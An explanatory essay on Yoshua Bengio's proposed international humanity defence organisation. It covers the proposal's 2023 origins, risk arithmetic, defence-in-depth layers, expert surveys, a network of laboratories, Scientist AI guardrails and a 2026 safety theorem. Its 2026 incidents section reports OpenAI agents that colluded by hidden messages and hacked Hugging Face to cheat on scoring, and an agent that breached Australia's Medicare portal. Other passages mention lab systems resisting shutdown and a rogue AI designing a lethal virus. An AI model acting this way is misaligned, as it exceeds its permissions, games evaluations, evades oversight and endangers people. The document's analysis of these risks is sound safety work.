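# Proposals for an international organisation to defend humanity against catastrophic technology

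## Bengio's call and the comparison with national defence

A humanity defence organisation is a proposed public body, run jointly by many states, that would protect humanity against events capable of destroying it, roughly as a defence ministry protects one country. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called for one in an interview in October 2023. He is a professor at the Université de Montréal and the founder of Mila, a Quebec research institute. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for work on deep learning, the technique behind current AI systems.

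According to Best of AI's *‘AI Godfather’ Yoshua Bengio* (2023), a short summary of the interview, Bengio talked about biosecurity and nuclear launches as well as AI, and the organisation would guard against "events that could otherwise destroy us". Read literally, that mandate includes an engineered pandemic in which AI played no part. But Bengio has worked out the details only for AI, so only that part of the proposal is specific enough to test.

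*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time; in mid-2023 that was OpenAI's GPT-4. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. None exists yet, but Bengio (2023) suggests in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* that one might launch millions of computer viruses, coordinated in a way that no human team could devise.

A *rogue AI* is a powerful AI system that pursues harmful goals, whether or not anyone intended it to. In his May 2023 blog post *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, Bengio imagines someone asking an AI system to fix climate change. The system designs a virus that kills much of humanity, because people were the main obstacle and the instructions were unclear about what counts as harm. *Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer correct or shut down an AI system, for instance because it has copied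 itself onto computers all over the world. Early signs of this have appeared in laboratories. Business Today (2026) reported Bengio's remark that advanced systems there were resisting shutdown or trying to save themselves by hacking other computers. *Countermeasures* are defences prepared in advance against a rogue AI or an attack made with AI, such as a monitoring system that detects a new pathogen early.

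Rogue AI, in Bengio's usage, overlaps with loss of control but also includes AI that does what a malicious user wants. If a terrorist orders an AI to design a pathogen, the AI is rogue even though the terrorist has perfect control over it, and an off-switch that only the terrorist can use protects nobody.

### How the proposal took shape in 2023

In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio writes that it was wrong and short-sighted of him to ignore for so long that AI research could serve harmful ends as well as good ones. ChatGPT and GPT-4 led him to cut his estimate of the time until superhuman AI from between 20 and 100 years to between 5 and 20, the range he gives in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, from June 2023. By then he had signed an open letter asking for a halt to the development of more powerful systems, and a one-sentence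 declaration that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. LeCun, his fellow prizewinner, publicly disagreed with both.

The outline of the proposal was in place by 25 July 2023, when Bengio testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee. *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (Bengio, 2023) made three recommendations. First, governments should regulate AI through mandatory standards, independent audits and criminal penalties for building systems with dangerous capabilities. Second, they should fund far more open research on AI safety. Third, they should invest at once in countermeasures against rogue AIs and against people who use AI to attack. Several highly secure laboratories under multilateral oversight would do this work.

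Bengio told the hearing that countermeasures were needed because "no regulation is gonna be perfect", and he asked for spending on safety at least equal to what the world invests in making AI more capable (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). The subcommittee's chairman, Senator Richard Blumenthal, had called in his opening remarks for a regulatory agency that would also fund research on countermeasures. Blumenthal had read the witnesses' written testimony beforehand, so he was probably echoing Bengio's idea rather than arriving at it independently.

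Nine days later Bengio sent a shorter version to a working group of the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which advises the US government. Bengio (2023), in *NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio*, regrouped the recommendations under governance and research, and distinguished more sharply between two kinds of research. Academic laboratories would do safety research openly, while work on countermeasures would be classified and shared only among the laboratories doing it. The statement also recommends, as the Senate version did not, that the United States first talk to China and agree on principles for managing AI risks, then bring in other countries. This is hard to reconcile with the countermeasures plan, which Bengio wanted to entrust to a coalition of democracies that would keep its work secret from everyone else, presumably including China.

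Bengio set out the full argument in his essay *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, which the *Journal of Democracy* published online in September and printed in its October 2023 issue (Journal of Democracy, *Yoshua Bengio*). He explained why the laboratories should be independent, non-profit and spread over several countries, and why an umbrella organisation should coordinate them.

The name came last, and it appears in the headline of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *‘AI Godfather’ Yoshua Bengio*, an interview that WIRED also ran: "We need a humanity defense organization". The magazine's newsletter, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023), names the science writer Susan D'Agostino as the interviewer and lists leading experts' reasons for disagreeing about the danger as one of the topics. The essay and the NAIAC statement contain the institutional details.

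In December 2023, Bengio again asked the Senate for several government-funded, non-profit laboratories in different democracies (*Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, 2023). He proposed a network of such laboratories once more in October 2024, in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* (Bengio, 2024).

### The argument for a Plan B

Bengio begins with the ways rules fail. Some countries will have weak rules on AI or none. Companies and armed forces may cut corners when competing. Terrorists and criminal gangs will ignore the rules, and careless people will break them without meaning to. The rules may also come too late or fail to address the danger, since nobody yet knows the best way to measure it. "Beyond regulation, humanity needs a Plan B," Bengio concludes. States already apply this reasoning to national defence. Even a country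 with excellent criminal law keeps an army, because some threats come from people its courts cannot reach.

The Decoder's *Yoshua Bengio fears catastrophic AI risks, calls for 'defense of humanity' organization* quotes Bengio on the limits of regulation. He said in the interview that it can make a catastrophe less likely or, equivalently, "push back the time when something really bad is going to happen". For example, if a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year, the average wait for it is 50 years, and rules that halve the yearly chance extend the average wait to 100 years. That is a large gain, but the danger remains, and what happens when the catastrophe comes depends on the defences people have built in the meantime.

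Bengio says in the FAQ that it is unclear how well existing defences, such as police forces, cybersecurity teams and intelligence services, would hold against something cleverer than the humans they were developed to stop. A sceptic in the same dialogue objects that nobody can prepare against a machine that does not exist, just as engineers could not have written aircraft safety rules before the Wright brothers flew. Bengio answers that rules on biological agents already work without anyone knowing the exact pathogen in advance, and that governments are too slow to wait. This seems right for monitoring, licensing and audits. It is less convincing for countermeasures, because many have to fit the attack, and a filter against one kind of malicious software may do nothing against another.

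Bengio's other argument is that the stakes are so large that even the tiniest probability of a nuclear war or of human extinction is unacceptable. Taken literally, this principle would also rule out building very capable defensive AI, meaning AI made to detect, block or repair the harm done by other AI systems, because a laboratory that builds it has some probability of causing the disaster. Bengio warned the Senate of this danger in December 2023, saying that until researchers make more progress on control, the defenders must not start an AI race and so create the danger they want to avoid. The case for the research therefore has to be that it removes more risk than it adds.

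The FAQ has a formula that helps here, though Bengio wrote it to poll experts on the overall risk and not to judge the laboratories. It combines four probabilities:

- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a price that a midsize company can afford.
- B: if so, someone will deliberately give it a catastrophic goal.
- C: if A holds, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, meaning that it acts on goals its makers did not intend.
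- D: even after B or C, existing defences will protect us.

The chance of catastrophe is then approximately

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

For a catastrophe to happen, the machine has to become possible to build, someone has to use it to cause harm, on purpose or by mistake, and the defences have to fail. Regulation mainly addresses the first two conditions, and countermeasures address the third.

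Bengio attached no values to the letters, so the ones here are only illustrative. If all four probabilities are 0.5, the chance of catastrophe is about 19%. Strict rules that cut B and C to 0.1 each reduce it to just under 5%. Countermeasures good enough to raise D to 0.9 then reduce it to about 1%. This is the Plan B argument at its strongest, because the rules and the countermeasures multiply each other's effect.

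But if the countermeasures turn out mediocre and raise D only to 0.6, while the laboratories' own experiments push C, the chance of a dangerous mistake, back up to 0.5, the total comes to 11%, more than twice the figure for rules alone. Whether a Plan B helps therefore depends on how safely the defenders can work, and we can't judge that from how much is at stake.

A reliable way to build safe AI would make defensive AI much less hazardous to develop. Fortune (2026) reported in January 2026 that Bengio's optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the previous year, because his latest research pointed to a technical solution for the largest safety risks. He was by then pursuing that research through LawZero, a non-profit launched in June 2025. Defences would still be needed even if the research succeeded because, as Bengio argued in May 2023, knowing how to build a safe superintelligence does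 not stop someone else from building a dangerous one.

### How far the comparison with an army holds

Bengio argues that the laboratories should keep much of their work confidential, as military researchers do, because publishing their defences would help attackers, or a rogue AI with internet access, to find a way round them. The difference, he says, is that the expected conflict is between humanity and rogue AIs. This difference is important because it affects who gives the orders, where the defenders are placed and whom they watch.

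A defence ministry has one chain of command, which ends with a government, whereas Bengio's organisation would have many members and, by design, no supreme commander. Bengio insists in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that no single person, company or government should be able to abuse the power of advanced AI, and a general in charge of the world's best defensive systems would be well placed to do so. The drawback is that the organisation would act more slowly, because software can spread in minutes and a committee of states takes longer than that to decide.

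In the NAIAC statement, Bengio proposes that the laboratories develop the defensive methods and coordinate closely with member countries' national security agencies, which would help identify weak points and put the defences in place. The organisation itself would not do the fighting, so despite its name it looks more like a shared weapons laboratory than an army. Each member would keep its own chain of command for emergencies, and the 2023 documents contain little detail on who would get them to act together.

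An army can hold a border or guard a coast, but defence against a rogue AI also lacks an equivalent territory. As Bengio describes in the 2024 paper, a rogue AI could copy itself onto poorly secured computers anywhere and from there threaten countries with excellent security. Strong defences in one country are therefore of little use if its neighbours have none. On this point public health is a closer parallel than war, and Bengio also draws it when he remarks that borders do not stop computer viruses any more than biological ones.

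The comparison with national defence is hardest to apply to the source of the threat. Defence ministries mostly guard against other states. The 2024 paper lists adversaries armed with advanced AI as a threat to national security, but it lists rogue AI separately, as a threat to humanity that could emerge at home as easily as abroad, even in a member's own laboratory, through carelessness or by design. Deterrence, which armies rely on heavily in peacetime, is also less effective here, because the threat of retaliation may restrain a government but does nothing to prevent an accident.

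Armies have sometimes overthrown the governments they served, and the usual remedy is to put soldiers under civilian control. Bengio wants similar oversight, but he goes further than any defence ministry by proposing that laboratories share their progress. If one of them produced a rogue AI, the others would then have systems at least as capable to use against it. The equivalent in national defence would be to keep several armies of equal strength in case one mutinied.

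## What the organisation would defend against, and at which stage

A disaster that ends humanity has to start, spread and reach everyone, and people can try to stop it at each point. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) sorts these efforts into three layers. *Prevention* keeps a catastrophe from happening. *Response* keeps it from growing into a global catastrophe, one that might threaten the future of civilisation. *Resilience* lets enough people survive a global catastrophe to rebuild. An international body could be very useful in one layer and nearly useless in another, so it helps to consider each layer separately.

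### Dividing effort among the layers

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues write the probability p that a given risk causes extinction as a product:

p = c × g × e

Here c is the probability that the risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that this catastrophe becomes global, and e is the probability that the global catastrophe ends in extinction. If, for illustration, c is 0.4, g is 0.25 and e is 0.1, the chance of extinction is 1%, and halving any of the three lowers it to 0.5%. But subtracting 0.05 from e halves the chance of extinction, while subtracting 0.05 from c only lowers it to 0.875%. The advice is therefore to ask how many times the available money could halve each probability.

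For some risks, one layer is not worth funding. When a large asteroid strikes, the damage is global almost at once, so g is close to 1 and nobody can do much to lower it. The money should go into deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies. Where all three layers have a decent chance of working, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend funding all of them, provided the total budget is fairly large, because the cheap improvements in any one layer run out. A new organisation with little money should probably begin with the layer whose chance of failure it can halve most cheaply, and leave the rest to others.

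The formula counts only extinction. Someone who wants to save as many lives as possible would put more emphasis on prevention and early response, which also help in the far more common disasters that could never kill everyone. The choice of goal matters for pandemics. The review *Extinction of the human species* concludes that the likelihood and scale of pandemics strongly justify preventing them, but that it is unclear how plausibly they could cause extinction.

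### An engineered pandemic

Suppose terrorists release an engineered virus. The harm is deliberate, it grows through many moderate steps as people infect each other, and it reaches distant places because travellers carry the virus.

Prevention starts with controlling access to materials. Bengio notes in his FAQ that individuals can now order microbes carrying new DNA whose potential as a weapon even a biologist would find hard to assess. He suggests making such orders difficult for anyone who has not registered as a trusted buyer. An international body could get countries to apply the same rule, so that a buyer refused in one country could not order from another. It could do much less to find terrorists, which is a job for national police and intelligence services.

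Such a body could do most at the response stage. If infections double every four days, starting measures 20 days earlier means dealing with one thirty-second as many cases. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend detecting damage early, keeping the capacity to respond permanently ready and having plans that people can carry out quickly. An international body could pay for monitoring in countries that can't afford it and settle in advance who does what. It would still depend on honest reports from its members, and blaming those who cause outbreaks encourages everyone to be careful but also to hide any outbreak they cause.

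To defeat resilience, the virus would have to reach submarine crews, isolated peoples and anyone in a shelter. Researchers disagree about how much purpose-built shelters would add, given that so many isolated groups already exist. *No Place to Hide?*, a study of which regions could best withstand global catastrophes, found that no place on Earth is resilient to all of them. Australia did well across the widest range of scenarios, but it would still depend on continued trade and cooperation. An international body could plausibly arrange agreements on food and trade before an emergency.

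### A rogue AI

In the AI scenario in *Defence in Depth* (2020), a system unexpectedly learns to improve itself and then kills people to stop them interfering with its objectives. The paper classed the origin as "unseen", because the people who set it off would not know that it could happen. Developers have since had years of warnings, so a similar disaster would now fit better among accidents, where people foresaw the harm as a possibility, or among malicious acts. Preventing it would then depend less on searching for unknown dangers and more on safety procedures, failsafe designs and limits on access.

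At the prevention stage, an international body could write common safety standards and fund research into AI that its makers can control. AI companies would still decide whether to apply the standards and research, unless governments required it.

Responding to a rogue AI is harder than responding to a virus. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues expect a rogue AI to do its damage in a few very large steps, which leaves few chances to intervene, although blocking even one step would achieve a lot. Similarly, in the FAQ, Bengio worries most that someone will find an improved algorithm, scale it up and get a system far more capable than any before it. Defenders would have no time to invent countermeasures, so they would need them ready in advance. He says current cybersecurity is designed for attacks with a single, carefully written piece of code, not for many different programs launched at once. His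 proposed laboratories would work on this gap, partly with defensive AI.

*Defence in Depth* also warns against plans that the emergency would disable, such as instructions for a power cut that exist only on a computer. Emergency communications for a rogue AI therefore have to work without the networks it might control. Each government could test this within its own country, but only a joint exercise would show whether governments can still reach each other.

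Resilience may fail completely against an AI whose goal was to kill everyone because, unlike a virus, it could look for survivors and anticipate where they would hide. Against such a system e might be close to 1, and under the halving rule the money would then go to prevention and response. Stored food and manual backups would still help against a weaker AI that knocked out power stations and hospitals without hunting anyone, much as they would after any large cyberattack.

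### What better defences are worth

The formula in Bengio's FAQ deals mainly with prevention and response. Its letters stand for knowing how to build a cheap superhuman AI (A), deliberate misuse (B), dangerous misalignment (C) and defences that hold (D). The chance that the defences fail, 1 − P(D), roughly corresponds to g. Nothing in the formula corresponds to e, because Bengio also counts severe damage to democracy and human rights as catastrophic, and that can happen without threatening human survival.

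Suppose P(A) is 0.5, P(B) and P(C) are 0.2 each, and P(D) is 0.8. If B and C are independent, the chance that at least one of them happens is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36. The chance of catastrophe is then 0.5 × 0.36 × 0.2 = 3.6%. These numbers are again only illustrative, but they show how much each kind of improvement would achieve.

| Change to the example | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 3.6% |
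| P(D) rises from 0.8 to 0.9 | 1.8% |
| P(B) and P(C) both fall from 0.2 to 0.1 | 1.9% |
| P(B) falls to zero and P(C) stays at 0.2 | 2.0% |

Raising P(D) to 0.9 would do slightly more good than stopping every malicious user, because careless users would remain. Laws, company policies and police work are already directed at B and C, so the distinctive job of a humanity defence organisation would be to raise P(D).

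This result depends on the defences already being fairly good. Raising the chance that they hold from 0.8 to 0.9 halves the chance that they fail, but raising it from 0.3 to 0.4 cuts the chance of failure by only a seventh. The defences also have to hold against every attack. If they have a 90% chance of holding against any single attack, the chance that they hold against ten independent ones is about 35%.

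Bengio says that restricting access to such AI by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the overall risk by almost as much. If a million people have access and each has a one-in-a-million chance of causing B or C, the chance that somebody does is about 63%. With a thousand people, it is about 0.1%. Countermeasures would have to be extraordinarily good to match that, and Bengio says he would not trust defensive AI alone. But limits on access work only until somebody leaks or steals the system, after which only the defences remain.

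### Two incidents in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the attack for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) a test of hacking skill, in which some tasks were impossible by mistake. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to leave each other messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the scoring worked so that they could cheat. Their written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task.

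This resembles Bengio's C, since nobody had asked for an attack, although the agents were far less capable than the AI he has in mind. The implications for D are less clear. Hugging Face had cut the agents off by 13 July, but much of the activity had stopped the day before, when a large share of the agents' runs ended at the same time. The investigators don't know why, so the defenders may not deserve all the credit.

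An international body could hardly have prevented the attack. The agents communicated through a store of software packages inside OpenAI's own systems, and an outsider could not have seen the weakness without a right to inspect those systems. OpenAI has since said that agents had used such message boards in training from May onwards, so a warning might have been possible, but only if the company had noticed them at the time and told someone.

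The body could have made more of a difference afterwards. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI by agreement with the company, which chose the dates they could study and could remove non-public information from their report. They could not run the main model involved, and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards was outside their remit. They stand by their conclusions but acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, which affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. A public body with a legal right to all this would not have to worry about being invited back, but it would have that right only if the company's home government, in OpenAI's case the United States, granted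 it.

The other incident happened a month earlier, in June, when an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government heard about it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The agent reached both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reports that he also raised it in a speech at the United Nations and that the agent may have got into three other government systems.

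An international body could have shortened the delay in this case. If OpenAI had reported the breach promptly through a shared channel, Australia could have checked the other three systems months sooner. Hugging Face might also have learned that OpenAI's agents were accessing systems without authorisation before it was affected too. But the body could not have secured the portal, and national law can provide some of the same pressure to report. Australia now plans to penalise companies that do not notify it rapidly. International reporting would most help countries too small to pressure a foreign company.

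Both cases are evidence that prompt reporting and investigators with real powers are needed. They are weaker evidence that secret laboratories are needed to prepare countermeasures, because better containment at OpenAI would probably have stopped either incident.

### How large experts think the risk is

The best-known survey of AI researchers, run by AI Impacts in 2023, had 2,778 respondents. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or something similar was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for one version of the question, so a minority with very high estimates must be raising the mean.

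The answer also depends heavily on who is asked. The same study questioned the audience of an event on the subject at Harvard, and the median answer was already between 40% and 60% before the event began. *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, in Scientific American, reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought many questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective. If many sceptics did the same, the published median is too high. AI Impacts replies that its invitation did not mention risk and that respondents who had given the subject little thought also had a median of 5%. This is a good answer to the suspicion that worried researchers produced the result, but a weaker answer to Dietterich's complaint that such questions promote the idea of an existential threat.

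*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main worry. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 77% were concerned about misinformation and 65% about the use of personal data without consent. These findings are compatible with the AI Impacts results, because a researcher can believe that AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. The answers date from the summer of 2024, before AI models that reason at length, and only 4% of the people invited took part, compared with 15% in the AI Impacts survey.

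A panel of experts gave newer forecasts in May and June 2026, shortly before the attack on Hugging Face. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports their median probability that, by 2100, AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. That probability is 2% if AI remains merely a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if by then AI matches or surpasses the best humans in mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave a 62% chance of a much smaller disaster by 2050, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Some panellists expected such disasters to frighten governments into acting before the worst could happen.

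There is no agreement on how likely the most extreme outcomes are. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates of the chance of doom, from below 0.01% for LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, with Bengio at 20%. However, the people listed do not all mean the same thing by doom.

Bengio's FAQ gives a procedure for combining differing expert estimates, which is to multiply the probabilities within each set of answers and then average the products. Suppose that half the experts put 0.9 on each of the three factors (A happening, B or C happening, and the defences failing) and the other half put 0.1 on each. The pessimists' product is 73%, the optimists' is 0.1%, and the average is about 36%. Averaging the answers first and then multiplying would give 12.5%, which is lower because it ignores the fact that the same experts are pessimistic about all three factors.

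A 2% chance of losing at least 800 million people is an expected loss of at least 16 million. Doubters can reject this arithmetic without rejecting preparation, because the calculation gives a poorly supported guess as much weight as a good one. Whether the expected loss justifies a new international organisation depends on how much of the risk such an organisation could remove and at what cost, which none of the surveys covered.

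### Present harms and the concentration of power

Other critics say that talk of extinction draws attention away from injustices that AI already causes and from the people who speak about them. Bengio accepts that those harms are important but denies that anyone has to choose between addressing them and preventing future ones. He asks whether we should ignore future sea levels because climate change is already causing droughts, and points out that audits, oversight and tests for harm serve both purposes. His argument holds for regulation but much less for the laboratories he proposes, since a countermeasure against a rogue AI does not help someone refused a loan by a biased system. If the laboratories and the work on present harms shared a budget, more money for one would mean less for the other.

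Bengio's view of the dangers has also shifted. *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, 2025) lists three kinds of catastrophe: chaos caused by weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control to rogue AIs. In April 2026 he told Wiblin, on the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that concentration of power was "probably even more likely" than loss of control. A small group might use AI to watch everyone, shape public opinion, destroy its opponents and build a dictatorship that eventually covers the world.

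He gave this ranking because he had become more optimistic about preventing unintended loss of control. The ranking therefore depends partly on his research at LawZero succeeding and on AI companies adopting the results, and critics doubt that the work will be ready in time. A Forecasting Research Institute panel provides some independent support for taking the danger of dictatorship seriously. Its experts put the chance that two more of the world's ten largest economies will turn authoritarian by 2040 at roughly 25% if AI progress is rapid, but expected little change without that assumption. Two more authoritarian countries would still be far from a worldwide dictatorship.

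A dictatorship that uses AI fits poorly into the three layers, because humanity might survive under it indefinitely, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave such outcomes out of their scheme. In Bengio's formula it belongs under B, because someone deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic goal. The usual defences might do little here, since the army and the police may take their orders from the dictator. Defensive AI could make matters worse, because a would-be dictator would have reason to seize an organisation that held the world's strongest such system. The laboratories that raised P(D) against a rogue AI could then raise P(B) as well.

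## How the laboratories would work

Bengio's main protection against anyone seizing the organisation is to make it a network of laboratories, no single one of which would be worth seizing. In a short blog post, *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs*, he writes that the plan depends on avoiding a *single point of failure*, meaning one laboratory, company or state whose failure would be enough to cause the catastrophe.

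### From discovery to defence

Bengio's *Journal of Democracy* essay proposes independent non-profit laboratories in several democracies. A company's investors expect growing revenue, so the company would hide important discoveries from its rivals, and if it alone had such a discovery, it could become a single point of failure. It would also have a reason to build AI that acts autonomously, because such AI has more commercial uses, even though AI that can't act by itself is safer. Governments would provide most of the money but not run the laboratories, because a government might want to use the AI against other countries or its own opposition.

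Every laboratory would have the same mission, "the safe defense of humanity against eventual rogue AIs", and the rules would forbid using AI for military or economic dominance. Within the network, researchers would share safety methods, countermeasures and discoveries that make AI more capable. Bengio expects that, apart from the secrecy, they would work much as academics do, with groups trying different approaches, competing a little and building on each other's results.

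Suppose a laboratory in Canada finds a way to recognise malicious software that rewrites itself every few minutes. It sends the method to the laboratories in the other countries, which try to defeat it and send back improvements. The members' security agencies then install the finished version in hospitals, power stations and government networks. If the same research also produces a better way to design medicines, the network passes it on to universities and companies. Bengio also wants the network to share some safety methods with every country, including those outside the coalition.

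It could be difficult to tell which by-products are harmless, since AI that is good at designing medicines can often design poisons too. The handover to security agencies has a similar problem, because knowing the weak points in a power grid is as useful for attacking it as for defending it. The ban on seeking dominance applies to the laboratory, but the agencies that receive its work also spy on other countries and sometimes sabotage them.

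### Why the defenders would have to build what they fear

Bengio thinks it is logical to get help that is smarter than humans when the enemy is too. When he launched LawZero, he said that a safeguard has to be "at least as smart" as the agent it monitors (*Nonprofit LawZero to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI*, THE Journal, 2025). If a system writes a program too complex for its monitor to follow, the monitor cannot reliably predict what the program will do.

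Defensive AI has to be as capable as its opponent mainly where it must recognise a new plan of attack or respond to one quickly. Some other defences work however capable the attacker is. An air filter stops a virus no matter how skilled the virus's designer was, and a backup generator with no network connection is safe from hackers.

Bengio wants defensive AI to surpass rogue AI. He thinks it could because whoever builds a rogue AI will probably rely on the latest published research, while the laboratories would also have their own secret discoveries. This is plausible for a terrorist group, but much less so for a rogue AI that emerges inside a leading company, which also keeps its best methods secret. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 came from such a company.

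So the laboratories would have to keep up with the AI companies, which is expensive. A frontier-scale version of Bengio's own alternative would cost billions, according to Wiblin, and LawZero had raised about $35 million by April 2026. The laboratories would also be under pressure to take the same shortcuts as the companies. Bengio's most urgent request to companies is not to let AI they can't trust design the next generation of AI. A laboratory that followed this advice while the companies ignored it could soon be defending against systems far stronger than its own.

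Nobody yet knows how to build AI this powerful that is guaranteed to be safe, and money would not solve that problem. Bengio acknowledges this in the essay and adds that even slight misalignment could give a system a goal of preserving itself. A laboratory that used today's methods to match the most dangerous AI in the world might therefore create another dangerous system.

### A predictor without goals

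Bengio's proposed solution is *Scientist AI*. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a system that explains the world without trying to change it. One component generates theories to explain the data, and another uses those theories to answer questions in the form of probabilities. Wiblin compares it to a weather model, which forecasts rain but has no preference about whether it rains.

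Current systems first learn to imitate human writing, and developers then reward them for answers people like. Bengio thinks both steps can produce goals that nobody chose. A system that imitates people may pick up their drive to stay alive, and one rewarded for pleasing people may learn to flatter or deceive.

Scientist AI would learn from much of the same text, but in a different form. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company stating that its product is safe. The training data would record only that the company said this on a particular date. The predictor would have to infer from all the evidence whether the product is safe.

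Developers would also never reward the predictor for the effects of its answers, a property called *consequence invariance*. Suppose it forecasts that a bank will fail, depositors read the forecast and withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Rewarding the predictor for being right would inadvertently teach it that it can succeed by causing events. Under Bengio's rules, each training run uses a fixed set of data, so the bank's failure could enter a later dataset as a fact but could never count as a success for the forecast.

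The first use would be as a *guardrail*, a check on what another AI system proposes to do. If an agent proposed to install a software update in a hospital, the guardrail would estimate the probability that the update violates at least one plausible reading of a safety rule such as "do not endanger patients". It would block the update if that probability was above a limit that people had set. A guardrail like this might have stopped OpenAI's agents before they reached Hugging Face, if the company had applied it to every command.

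But a guardrail protects only against AI whose operators choose to install it, and a terrorist with a stolen system would leave it out. In Bengio's formula, guardrails mostly lower C, the chance of a dangerous mistake. The laboratories' special task is to raise the chance that defences hold once a rogue AI is loose, which requires more than guardrails. Scientist AI could help human researchers design vaccines or repair software without taking any action itself. This may not be enough if the attack moves too fast for people, and the 2025 paper accepts that defending humanity against a rogue system may require a safe superintelligent agent.

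Bengio told Wiblin in April 2026 that he was working on such an agent. It would use the honest predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, then choose actions based on these estimates. He said the mathematics behind the predictor's safety could be reused for the agent. However, the safety case LawZero published in July covers only the predictor.

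### What the 2026 theorem proves

A training run starts from random settings and could end with any of a vast number of different predictors. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, call a predictor dangerous if using it, even behind a guardrail, would raise the risk of some specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with a system that never answers. They then sort the possible predictors into bands according to how far their answers are from the ideal ones, which are the probabilities that a perfect reasoner would derive from the same data and starting assumptions. The result is

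P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training. Training can multiply the share in any band by at most C_bad. For example, if R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

The proof takes a few lines. Training can move probability between bands, but the overall share of dangerous predictors is an average of the shares in each band, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. The safety argument therefore depends almost entirely on the reasons for believing that R_shell and C_bad are small.

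Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell should be small because causing great harm takes many mistakes that fit together. Their example is a predictor that checks a mental health chatbot's replies. To seriously harm 100 healthy users, it might have to approve 100 harmful replies to each, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 0.01^10,000, or 10^-20,000.

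The theorem does not assume that the errors are independent, and the example shows how much depends on whether they are. One false belief about which remarks are harmless could produce thousands of errors at once, and the true share might then be much larger. C_bad should be small because consequence-invariant training gives no reward for reaching a particular outcome, so it could favour dangerous predictors only by accident. This is a good reason to expect it to favour them less than ordinary training does, but it does not give a value for C_bad.

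Nobody can calculate either quantity in practice. Researchers could test the claim about R_shell by training many predictors from different random starts and searching for dangerous ones within a narrow band. Finding many would refute the claim, but the test could not prove it, because the search might miss dangerous predictors.

The theorem does not cover several of the dangers that matter most to a defence laboratory. These include people misusing an honest predictor, attackers feeding it misleading questions, and several predictors interacting, as they might well do in a network of laboratories. The ideal answers also depend on the quality of the data, so even a perfect predictor will underestimate a new kind of attack if nothing in the data hints that it is possible.

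LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) accurately describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. Bengio sounded more certain in January 2026, when he told Fortune he was "very confident" that AI without hidden goals was possible. The theorem makes his claim more believable for a predictor that meets its conditions, but building such a predictor at the scale of the leading companies' systems is a separate task.

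### Objections to Scientist AI

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that even a filter stronger than the AI it checks can miss dangerous outputs, and that if a Scientist AI were trustworthy and as capable as the untrusted AI, there would be no reason to use the untrusted one. The second point is correct, but the laboratories would not decide which AI everyone else uses. Companies have already built their agents, and an imperfect filter on them is better than none.

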